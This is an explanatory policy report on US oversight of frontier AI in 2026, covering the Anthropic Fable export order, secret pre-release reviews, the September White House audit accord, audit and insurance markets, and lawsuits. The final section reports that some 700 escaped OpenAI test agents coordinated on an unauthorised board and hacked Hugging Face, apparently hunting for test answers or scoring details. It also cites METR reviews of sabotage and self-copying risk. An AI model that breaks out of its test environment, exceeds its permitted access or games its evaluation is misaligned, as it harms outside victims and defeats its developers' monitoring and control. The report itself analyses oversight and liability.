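Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can send a single company a private letter requiring it to get a licence, without first making a public rule. It has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented because it applied to foreigners from every country and to a product that had faced no export restrictions.

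Bloomberg published the department's letter on 16 June. One of the rules the letter cited concerns military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter didn't identify any such use of Fable. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises a more basic problem. Fable's users receive answers but never see the model's weights or source code, so Anthropic may not have "released" any technology. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Its rule on releases inside the United States also leaves out compiled software, even though a skilled user can sometimes work out the source code from it.

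The government could respond that access to Fable gives away the technology, because foreign rivals can train their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic itself has complained of Chinese companies doing this. The essay considers the argument weak because the department's own rules do not count the mere possibility of access to technology as a release.

Rozenshtein finds the order more defensible. Export rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers about cyberattacks might fit that definition. But to ban all foreign use on this basis, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers. In January, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members doubted that existing law was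 enough.

Export controls are also poorly suited to keeping a model from Americans, who lost access to Fable only because Anthropic could not separate them from foreign users. A developer that checked its customers' nationality could keep serving Americans under the same order, although it would still lose its foreign business.

Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic, asked a federal court on 23 June to overturn the order. It argued, among other claims, that the government had exceeded its powers under the export-control and emergency-powers statutes, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the court had little time to rule while they were in force.

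### Is this a licensing system?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, and the libertarian Cato Institute both answer yes. The Center for American Progress argues that the administration now determines what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them. It says the framework is voluntary "in name only" because the Anthropic order implicitly threatens every other developer. It doesn't rule out that the order was legitimate, and has argued that the government may need to act against a dangerous model. But it objects to a president doing so in secret, without authority from Congress, while punishing companies he dislikes.

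*The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), written for Cato, argues that the arrangement may be worse than formal approval of the kind the Food and Drug Administration gives new medicines, which Londoño also opposes for AI. A regulator created by Congress would have to act within powers defined in law, give public reasons and allow companies to appeal. The informal process offers none of these protections, and Anthropic had to negotiate privately to get its models back.

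GPT-5.6 is the best evidence for the charge, since OpenAI waited for approval before a broad release. The Fable order was closer to a product recall, because it came after the launch. The order also gives little support to Londoño's claim that companies that avoid the tests will probably face retaliation. Anthropic had taken part in government testing and lost access to the market anyway. Nobody has yet shown what happens to a company that openly refuses a review.

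#### The case for voluntary vetting

Ball and Frazier had proposed a more modest system on 5 May, before the order. Developers would give CAISI any model with materially new capabilities two or three weeks before release. If CAISI found a serious cyber threat, it would tell CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency. CISA could then use an existing emergency fund to pay for help finding and fixing weaknesses, as long as its director determined that a specific, significant incident was likely to occur imminently. This would give local governments and small organisations, which often have weak defences, time to prepare.

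They argued that this needed no new law and that developers had good reasons to agree. A developer that skipped testing shortly before a major cyberattack would face a public backlash. Developers would also be better off with a short, predictable test than with a mandatory review, and cooperating might persuade the government not to impose one.

The proposal addresses a real problem, because developers learn what their models can do weeks or months before the people who have to defend against them do. However, it depended on "publicly disclosed, objective evaluations" and on clearly established threats. The administration adopted the early access but kept the benchmark and the framework secret. Ball and Frazier did not discuss export controls when they reviewed the powers the president might use. The June order showed that taking part in voluntary tests didn't protect a company from compulsion.

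### Custom or coercion?

Pre-release testing may have become harder to refuse as it became customary. After two years of it, a developer that refused would have to explain why to customers, governments and its own staff. Alternatively, companies may cooperate because the government could use an unrelated power against them.

Custom explains fairly well why developers give governments access to their models. OpenAI and Anthropic began sharing theirs long before the export controls, and the May agreements also preceded the controls. Developers also let the UK institute test models, although it has no power to stop an American release. The May agreements are less clear evidence, though, because the White House was already considering a review system and had recently taken severe action against Anthropic in another dispute.

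That dispute concerned military uses of Anthropic's models. In February and March the president and the defence secretary designated the company a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing business with it. In April a court refused to suspend the designation, after weighing the financial harm to one company against the military's need to control its AI supply during a war (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*). In August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, according to Fortune (2026), which expected the government to fight the ruling.

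Lin's ruling makes coercion more plausible, but it doesn't show that the Commerce Department had the same motive. Other evidence on the export order is mixed. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. But officials lifted it after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards, as they would if the security concern was genuine. They also asked OpenAI to delay a model, so Anthropic was not their only target.

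Coercion explains OpenAI's limited launch better than custom does. Companies had no practice of holding back a finished product at the government's request, and OpenAI did so two weeks after seeing what had happened to its main rival. The company also said it was disappointed, which suggests it would not have chosen the delay.

A variation on the earlier inequality shows when such a threat works. Let D be the cost of delaying a launch for a review and S the loss from a shutdown. Let *p* be the chance of a shutdown if the company refuses the review, and *q* the chance if it agrees. The company does better by agreeing when

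D < (*p* − *q*)S.

Suppose a review costs $100 million and a shutdown $500 million. The review is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a shutdown by more than 20 percentage points, for instance from 40 percent to 10. If the government is just as likely to shut down a model it has tested as one it hasn't, the threat of a shutdown gives the company no reason to agree to a review. After the Fable order, a developer could reasonably doubt that testing alone would protect it. But if Sacks's account is right, Anthropic got into trouble by refusing a specific request, and a cautious rival would learn to accept such requests.

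Future events could show more clearly whether companies offer their models for review out of custom or because of coercion. If a court ruled that remote use of a model is not an export and companies kept doing so, custom would be the likelier cause. Requests for review from developers of open models, which the framework excludes, would also support custom. It would suggest coercion if companies withdrew once the threat was gone, or if records showed that officials mentioned export controls when they asked OpenAI to wait.

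### What an unpublished rule costs

Under the four-part test, the reviews have the strongest penalty of any voluntary scheme described so far, and a developer of closed models would find it risky to opt out. But outsiders can't tell what the government expects a company to do or whether it treats companies alike.

On 4 August the White House went through the framework with selected companies, which puts their rivals at some disadvantage. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely absent. A company that was not invited can't plan for a 30-day delay, and neither can its investors, if they don't know which capabilities would trigger one. Large developers can also ask officials informally how they interpret the rules, which is harder for a small firm without contacts in Washington.

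Allied governments don't know whether they count as trusted partners. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. If the UK institute had to wait until the American review ended, it would have less time to find problems before a launch. Foreign customers learned in June that they could lose access to a model overnight. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, cautions against treating the order as a deliberate "kill switch" aimed at Europe, because it may have reflected a legitimate security concern. A European hospital or bank that depends on an American model would still want to know when access could be cut off again.

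Secrecy also makes the government's decisions harder to challenge in court. Legion could ask a judge to overturn the Fable order because it was a formal directive. OpenAI agreed to an informal request, so its customers had no comparable order to contest. A court challenge can expose weak reasons for a decision. When the government had to submit its reasons for blacklisting Anthropic in the supply chain case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) described the record as "slim".

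A secret benchmark makes it harder for developers to train for the test and keeps attackers from learning which abilities worry the government most. But those reasons don't justify withholding the deadlines, the legal basis or the way a company can dispute a decision. Semafor reported that a coalition of more than two dozen organisations, from the left and the right, asked for the framework's release in September.

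### The bills in Congress

Congress could settle who may stop a release and on what grounds. By August 2026 its members had put forward several proposals:

- The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January, would apply export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. It would give an order like the one against Anthropic a firmer legal basis.
- The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluations of certain models before deployment.
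- The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, a discussion draft in July, outlines transparency rules and security testing for frontier models.
- The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act were both recent introductions in August. The Center for American Progress calls them early attempts to address some of the problems with the government's power to restrict models.

These proposals differ substantially. A law that only extended export controls would give the government more power without making it explain its decisions. The Center for American Progress proposes letting the executive restrict a model temporarily, but would require disclosure, provide access to the courts and possibly let Congress vote to override the decision. Londoño wants rules that apply only to significant risks. Anthropic wants any power to block models to follow a "transparent, fair, clear" process set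 out in statute.

Rasser (2026) adds in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government lacks proportionate remedies. A statute could let officials order a company to fix one safeguard or suspend one risky feature while the rest of the model stayed available. In September, however, the administration turned to another voluntary agreement, this time with six developers.

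## The September 2026 White House accord and the market for AI audits

On 29 September 2026, six AI companies promised the White House that outsiders would check their safety controls. The companies' 2023 pledges had covered tests of the models but did not specify who would check whether the companies kept them. The new accord gives that job to an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, but it does not define the criteria for the audit. Customers and insurers have started to ask for some AI certificates and tests, though mostly for ordinary business products.

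### The four commitments

The accord has fewer than 400 words. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text, under the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The American Presidency Project, an archive of presidential documents, calls it the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of checks:

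1. Internal controls monitor the models' capabilities and alignment (whether they pursue the aims their developer intended) during training and use. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" separately assesses whether the controls work as intended.
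4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors. It also makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

The signers also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, as Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). They accepted that turning the four steps into law might eventually make sense.

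The companies were already taking some of the accord's measures or had promised to, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Most safety frameworks already describe monitoring for biological and cyber threats. The clause on unintended hacking was a response to the break-ins that OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers had disclosed over the summer.

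The second commitment depends on how much power the internal team has. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before its models broke into Hugging Face, according to Duball. A team that can only send warnings might not have changed that outcome. Companies committed to "empower" the team, but the accord doesn't give it the right to stop a test or launch.

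### Who signed, and what "morally binding" means

More than 30 people sat at the table with President Trump, but only six company leaders signed the accord, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). They were Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Microsoft did not sign, although it builds its own models and owns stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon did not sign either. Both companies had signed the 2023 pledges and published safety frameworks, so they had not rejected voluntary commitments in general.

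Trump called the accord "morally binding" and, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, "almost like a constitution". A company that breaks it faces no stated penalty. Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and promised to appoint someone to oversee the agreement.

Eric Barbry, a French lawyer, asked who would punish companies that failed to comply. But he also thought companies could not simply ignore a voluntary code while calls for regulation were growing louder. On that reading, "morally binding" means that breaking the commitment has political consequences. A signer that failed to hire an auditor would embarrass a president who had put his name on the document, and would give Congress a reason to legislate. The consequences depend on whether the president wants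 to hold companies to the accord, and Trump said the same day that he would never "stifle" the technology.

The signers made modest claims for the accord. Amodei and Zuckerberg each called it a start, and Musk described it as "grading each other's homework". Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, was more positive, calling it in many ways a good step towards a standard for self-regulation. Londoño had earlier attacked the government's secret model reviews, whereas the accord at least has a public text. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on internet policy, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the harm to Americans. A week before the accord, over 20 countries had gone further by calling for mandatory testing and independent reviews of the most advanced models.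 The United States, Britain, France, China and Russia did not join them.

### The December deadlines

The September text had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed on some dates with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. SpaceX took the place of xAI, which it now owns. Stan lists five deadlines from the White House statement.

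| Deadline | What each company should do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Its size and powers |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, what the auditor may see and when the work must end |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Which controls, and how far away the final date may be |
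| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | How strict the minimum should be |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check whether the company is complying | What happens if the committee finds a failure |

Each company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs any standards for the auditor to apply. The board committee should meet by the day the standards are due, so its first review may have little to examine beyond plans. The committee may also meet without an external report, since the auditor's findings have no deadline.

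A company could therefore meet every deadline before anyone tests a single control. That may be reasonable for a new scheme's first two months, because companies need time to write standards and auditors need time to learn the systems. But the first results in January will mostly show whether companies have set up the right offices. Under the four-part test, hiring an auditor by a fixed date is a definite act that the task force can check. The penalty for missing the date is still unclear, and Microsoft and Amazon have shown that a large developer can stay out.

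### What an audit needs

The accord's four layers resemble the way listed companies check their financial reporting. Managers run internal controls, internal auditors check them, an outside firm gives its own opinion, and a committee of the board receives the reports. This works only if the auditor has criteria to apply, access to evidence, the necessary skills and enough independence to report bad news, and if somebody relies on the result.

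| Need | Audit of financial controls | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Published criteria that many companies share | Whether controls work "as intended", with minimum standards set inside each company |
| Access | Auditors inspect records and test the controls | Not specified |
| Competence | Professional qualifications | Not specified |
| Independence | Detailed rules on conflicts of interest | Required but not defined |
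| A reader | Investors, lenders and regulators | A committee of the company's own board |

#### Criteria

The usual benchmark for financial controls is the COSO framework, according to Governance Authority's glossary entry *Internal Control over Financial Reporting*. Two auditors who apply it to the same company should therefore look for roughly the same things. The accord's test is whether controls work as intended, and the company decides what it intends. If one developer intends its filter to block 99 percent of requests for help with a biological weapon and another intends to block 80 percent, both could get a clean report, although the second filter lets through 20 times as many requests. Scott Wisor's objection to the Illinois audits, that an auditor can confirm every promise in a weak framework, applies here too.

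#### Access and competence

To judge whether a monitoring system works, an auditor needs more than a written policy. It may need logs of what the models did, interviews with the staff who read the alerts, and permission to plant a harmful request to see whether anyone notices. The company being audited can limit this access in the contract. It can also narrow the audit's scope, for example by including the filters on its public chatbot but excluding the models its researchers use internally.

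The phrase "auditor or evaluator" covers two different professions. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits and so has a commercial interest in stricter rules for them. In *The giant loophole in the White House AI deal*, Desai (2026) points out that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while audit professionals know how to assess controls and evidence. Neither skill automatically qualifies someone for the whole job. An accounting firm might confirm that a company ran every planned test without noticing that the tests were too easy, and a team of hackers might expose a weak model without asking who had approved it.

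#### Independence

Desai mainly objects that the accord does not define independence or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm to help design its controls and later hire the same firm to judge them. Accounting has had a similar problem. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from the energy company Enron for auditing its accounts and $27 million for other services in 2000, a year before Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. Congress responded in 2002 by barring auditors from selling many such services to the companies they audit and by creating a public board to inspect the auditors.

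Who chooses the auditor also matters, as an example with invented numbers shows. An auditor has found a serious flaw and expects to earn $10 million in future profit from the client. If managers control the contract, reporting the flaw brings a 60 percent chance of losing the contract, an expected loss of $6 million. Keeping quiet brings a 10 percent chance that the flaw will come out and cost the auditor $30 million in lost business elsewhere, an expected loss of $3 million, so the auditor is better off keeping quiet. If an independent board committee controls the contract and the chance of losing it falls to 20 percent, the expected loss from reporting falls to $2 million and reporting becomes the better choice.

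The accord's committee oversees the auditors and receives their reports, but the text doesn't give it the power to hire and dismiss them. The internal team also needs protection from the managers it reviews, so internal auditors usually report to the board or its audit committee, as Governance Authority's *Internal Audit Independence* explains. The accord sends the internal team's findings to the board committee, which is one of its better provisions. But an internal team works for the company, so it cannot replace an outside auditor.

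#### A reader who relies on the report

None of the four layers requires a company to publish the auditor's findings, so customers and regulators may not see them. The board committee can act on the findings, and directors who ignore a written warning may later have trouble defending themselves in court. Desai wants reports to set out their scope, limits and main findings, so that a buyer doesn't mistake a narrow test for a general endorsement. However, a company that expects to publish every finding has more reason to choose a narrow scope.

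### How METR reviews a developer's claims

METR, the nonprofit that compared company frameworks, had already done some of the work the accord describes. In October 2025 it reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, meaning that the model might take harmful actions of its own that contributed to a later catastrophe. The review did not cover people misusing the model, for example to make a weapon.

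Anthropic had concluded that the risk was very low but not zero. METR examined the evidence and reasoning and agreed with the conclusion but disagreed with parts of the argument. This kind of review is more demanding than checking whether a control works as intended, because the reviewer can say that the company's reasoning is poor. One weakness is that the company wrote the claim and selected much of the evidence.

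METR's assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 shows how much an outside assessment depends on the terms of access. OpenAI let METR see the model's reasoning and answered questions about how it had trained the model. METR also ran its own tests and found that GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by rapidly accelerating AI research, copying itself beyond human control or sabotaging its developer. But METR's conclusion relied partly on OpenAI's answers, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published report. METR disclosed the approval requirement, so readers could take it into account.

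METR had broader access when it later investigated Anthropic's hacking-test incidents, but it began that work after the harm had occurred. An auditor under the accord would need similar access before anything went wrong.

These reviews do fairly well on competence and, when METR publishes them, on having outside readers. As of 2025, METR took no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it accepted free access to models and computing credits. That reduces the pressure to please a client, but developers can still withdraw the access a nonprofit depends on. The arrangement would also be hard to copy at the scale the accord requires, because six large companies all need an auditor by the same date. Developers also didn't have to change anything when METR disagreed with them.

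### A standards body for the industry

An industry standards body could set common criteria. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed one in a July 2026 essay, and the proposal was still under discussion in September. The accord did not create such a body. It contains only the promise to meet regularly, and Amodei said after the signing that the mechanism for addressing AI's risks was "still under discussion".

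A standards body could fill several of the gaps. It could decide what a monitoring system must detect, how many attempts a tester should make and what an auditor needs to know about biology or hacking. This would spare companies the awkward task of writing the criteria for their own audits. The body could also keep a list of approved auditors, so that a developer couldn't simply hire the most lenient firm.

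Whether its rules had any force would depend on whether companies had to be members. In the US securities industry, nearly every brokerage that deals with the public must belong to FINRA, a private body supervised by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them, and a brokerage that leaves can't keep selling shares to the public. AI companies can decline to attend the accord's meetings and still sell their models.

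Who controls the body would matter just as much, because six companies that write a standard together may choose one they all already meet. They could also write one that suits their own way of building models and burdens a rival that works differently. Giving votes to outside scientists, government testers and customers would reduce both risks, though those groups know less about what happens inside the companies.

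### What ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 certify

Companies can already buy certificates for their AI work, but the best-known ones do not require tests of what an attacker could do with a frontier model. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers an organisation's AI management system. An accredited certifier examines whether the organisation has assigned responsibility for AI, assessed its effects on people, kept records and corrected mistakes. The certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks.

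Anthropic obtained this certificate in January 2025 from Schellman, the firm that Desai runs. Eighteen months later, Anthropic found that its models had broken into real organisations during hacking tests. The incidents don't show that the certificate was wrong, because a management audit checks whether a company has a process for finding and correcting such errors. It cannot guarantee that a particular test environment has no connection to the internet.

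AIUC-1 is closer to a product test. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that combines certification with insurance, and applies to AI agents, such as one that answers customers' calls and can issue refunds. Certification includes quarterly technical tests of the agent. AIUC and the American accountants' institute now offer it together with SOC 2, an examination of how a technology company protects its customers' data. Desai calls the combination a promising step, although Schellman works in the same market.

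| Check | What the assessor examines | The question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's policies, records and responsibilities | Does the organisation manage its AI work in an orderly way? |
| SOC 2 | Controls over security and related matters at a service company | Does the company protect its customers' systems and data? |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and the safeguards around it | Is the product safe and reliable enough for a business to use? |
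| Dangerous-capability evaluation | A model, often with its safeguards removed | How much harm could it help someone do? |

A model can do well on one test and raise concerns on another. A customer-service agent might refuse every improper request, protect private data and earn a certificate, even though its underlying model could attack hardened software if someone removed the safeguards. The business buying the agent cares mainly about refunds and its customers' data. It has little reason to pay for a test of whether the model could help make a pathogen, since most of that harm would fall on other people.

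### Who requires a certificate or a test?

Sellers of audits often predict that customers will soon demand them. Desai writes that differences between assessments "shape purchasing and deployment decisions". This is plausible, but Desai sells assessments. Actual requirements are less common and mostly concern other risks.

#### Governments and large customers

The clearest American purchasing rule dates from December 2025, when the White House budget office told federal agencies to obtain certain documents from companies that sell them language models, including an acceptable-use policy and a model, system or data card. Such cards, which companies had begun publishing voluntarily, thus became part of selling a model to the government. But the rule implements Trump's order against ideological bias in AI, so it mainly concerns whether a model is neutral. An agency could receive all the documents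 and still learn little about biological risk.

Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House's cyber office was drafting a tougher framework in the spring of 2026. It would have required the Pentagon to safety-test models before federal, state and local governments used them. The order Trump signed in June created a voluntary review instead.

OpenAI has proposed a federal framework with outside audits and a "procurement gate" that would make government purchases conditional on meeting the framework's requirements. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, examined what the proposal would need in practice and found that its most important parts, including the audits and the gate, depended on unstated prerequisites. An agency can't refuse an unaudited model until somebody has defined an audit and trained enough people to perform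 one. The accord faces the same problem in meeting its 31 December deadline.

Private customers can move faster because they only have to write a contract. Microsoft added AI systems to its vetting of suppliers in 2024 and accepts ISO/IEC 42001 certification as evidence of good practice. A supplier that wants Microsoft's business therefore has a strong reason to get certified. Such suppliers are usually much smaller than the customer, but a bank that buys access to one of the few leading models has less power to set conditions for OpenAI or Google.

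Frontier developers can even set conditions of their own, as Anthropic does for outsiders who run hacking tests on its unreleased models.

#### Insurers

Insurers could put pressure on AI companies by offering cover to those that pass a test, or by refusing to cover AI at all. Both were happening by early 2026.

Armilla, which sells cover through insurers at Lloyd's of London, assesses an AI system before insuring it and pays out if the system performs much worse than expected. For example, if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95 percent to 85 percent, the policy could cover the resulting losses. The assessment is a condition of the contract because the insurer needs the original accuracy rate to judge whether a later drop counts as a failure. AIUC similarly ties insurance for AI agents to its own standard. It earns money from both, so it also has a financial interest in how much certification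 companies think they need.

Other insurers have moved to exclude AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional clauses in January 2026 that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use them then.

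Shared models help explain insurers' caution. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 percent chance of a $1 million loss from AI in a given year. It expects to pay $10 million. If the losses are independent, the total will usually fall within about $6 million of that figure. If all 1,000 companies use the same model, and it fails either for all of them or for none, the expected payment is still $10 million, but there is a 1 percent chance of paying $1 billion. Checking each company separately would not reveal that danger, so the insurer would need to know about the model they share.

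This should make insurers interested in audits of frontier developers, since one good audit could inform thousands of policies. But an insurer that excludes AI from a policy no longer needs to know how safe the model is. The uninsured company then bears the loss itself, which gives it a reason to be careful, though not necessarily to buy a certificate.

#### Investors

Investors have mostly asked for information. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, one of the world's largest shareholders, published its expectations on responsible AI in 2023, including that boards should be accountable for how their companies develop and use it, but it did not require any particular certificate. Anthropic warned investors in its 2026 prospectus that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to Duball.

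A developer's shareholders also gain when it launches a model early, so they may not want a strict auditor. Their interest in strict auditing is strongest where an accident would hurt the company itself, for instance through a shutdown like the one that took Claude Fable 5 off the market in June. They have less financial reason to worry about harm to outsiders that costs the company nothing.

Together, these buyers have made some assurance worth paying for, but they haven't made frontier audits necessary. The firmest demand for frontier audits will come from Illinois, whose law requires them from 2028.

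### Does auditing favour large companies?

An audit has large fixed costs. If a thorough one cost $3 million, it would take 0.03 percent of revenue at a company with annual sales of $10 billion, but 10 percent at a company with sales of $30 million. A large developer might therefore welcome a rule that its smaller rivals could barely afford. Desai accepts part of this concern and warns that the market will have gaps if smaller firms can't afford to take part.

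Smaller companies also worry about who writes the rules. In August, Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that smaller labs were unhappy about the government's unpublished framework for reviewing models. If the accord's six signers now set the standards at their own meetings, a startup could be audited against controls that only a company with hundreds of safety staff can run.

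The usual response to concerns about the cost of audits for small companies is to match the audit to the risk. The accord addresses companies that train and deploy frontier models, which few small companies can afford to do. A startup that builds a scheduling tool on another company's model could have a short check of its own product and rely on the model developer's audit for the rest. Public criteria would lower the cost further, because auditors would no longer each have to invent a method and charge clients for it.

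The reply is weaker for a small company that trains a powerful model cheaply or removes the safeguards from an open one. An exemption based on size would leave out a developer that ought to be audited. A body like CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute could test such models at public expense, which would also mean that the developer doesn't choose its own examiner. A startup can rely on a large developer's audit only if it can read the report, and the accord does not require anyone to publish it.

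## Lawsuits and investigations after the Hugging Face break-in

The auditors in the White House accord are supposed to find weak controls before they cause harm. In July 2026 OpenAI learned about its weak controls from Hugging Face, the company its agents had attacked. By late November California and several nonprofits had sued OpenAI over the dangers of its models, and a federal consumer-protection inquiry covered both OpenAI and Anthropic. The plaintiffs rely mainly on general laws and use the companies' statements as evidence.

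### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could hack, in an environment that should have had no internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, where developers share AI models and datasets. The attack lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents got into five customer datasets and seemed to be looking for the answers to the test. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI would score it.

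OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. In a report on 26 August it acknowledged that the models had also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure, but said the incident had not affected its customers' data or its products. It promised stricter isolation, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring.

OpenAI had already published promises about these risks. Its safety framework required special safeguards to keep models with high cyber risk from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities (Fortune, 2026). According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI had also repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments secure enough to contain them. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escaped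 agents in the weeks before the attack.

### How a broken promise can lead to liability

#### Deception

Under US consumer law, a company deceives people if what it says or leaves out is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. If a developer tells customers that its staff watch every hacking test when nobody does, that claim can be illegal even though no law required the developer to make it. Promises about the future are harder to challenge. A company that sincerely promised to hire an auditor and later changed its mind has broken its promise, but it may not have misled anyone when it made it.

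In June 2026, before the break-in, Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, alleging deception. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens by citing OpenAI's web page on parental controls, followed by the words "Not so." PPC Land (2026) reports that the state also alleges negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation.

#### Negligence

A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and someone it owed that care suffers harm as a result. Industry custom is evidence of what is reasonable, so a developer that leaves its hacking tests connected to the internet will have trouble defending itself if most of its rivals keep theirs offline.

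Following custom is not a complete defence. In March 1928 two tugs, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, so the captains missed the weather warnings. Most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time, but in 1932 Judge Learned Hand held the tugs liable, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

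In a 1947 case, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose live monitoring costs $20 million and lowers the chance of a $500 million accident by five percentage points. It prevents an expected loss of $25 million, so a court could fault a company for skipping it. But if the company itself would bear only $100 million of the damage, monitoring saves it an expected $5 million, and it has no commercial reason to pay for the monitoring. Negligence law can correct this by making the company pay for the harm to others, if the victims can prove their case and the company can afford the damages.

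A promise can also create a duty of care. A company that takes on protecting others but does it carelessly may be liable to people who relied on it. Lawyers call this negligent undertaking. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from a private suit filed before the break-in, includes such a claim.

#### Claims by investors

Investors who buy shares in a stock-market listing can sue if the prospectus contained an important false statement or a misleading omission. Unlike with most other company statements, they don't have to prove that the company misled them intentionally or recklessly. Courts usually dismiss claims based on vague phrases such as "we take safety seriously", because a reasonable investor would not rely on them.

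A warning can also mislead investors if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, on this basis. Alphabet had warned that security problems could hurt its business but had not disclosed a flaw it had already found in its Google+ social network.

### The cases against the developers

The first official response came in early August, when 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, told OpenAI to preserve all material about the break-in, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). The main lawsuits followed in the autumn. The federal government also confirmed that autumn that it had begun an inquiry in the summer.

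| Date in 2026 | Who acted against whom | Main legal basis | What they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September | Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, against OpenAI | California's computer-crime law | An order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again |
| Mid-October (confirmed) | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), investigating OpenAI and Anthropic | Federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices | Documents and testimony |
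| 12 November | Four nonprofits against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX | California's Unfair Competition Law | A halt to new frontier models |
| 16 November | California against OpenAI | The Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance | Changes to OpenAI's practices, penalties, restitution and profits |

#### California's suit

California's case makes the most use of OpenAI's promises. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI's assurances about monitoring and secure testing misled customers and the public, and that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies", though that passage doesn't name them. The case uses the promises and policies as evidence of deception under the Unfair Competition Law, which creates the legal duty by banning unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

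California could win its public nuisance claim even if OpenAI had never published any promises about safety, because the claim concerns interference with rights that a community shares. The state argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who uses a computer connected to the internet.

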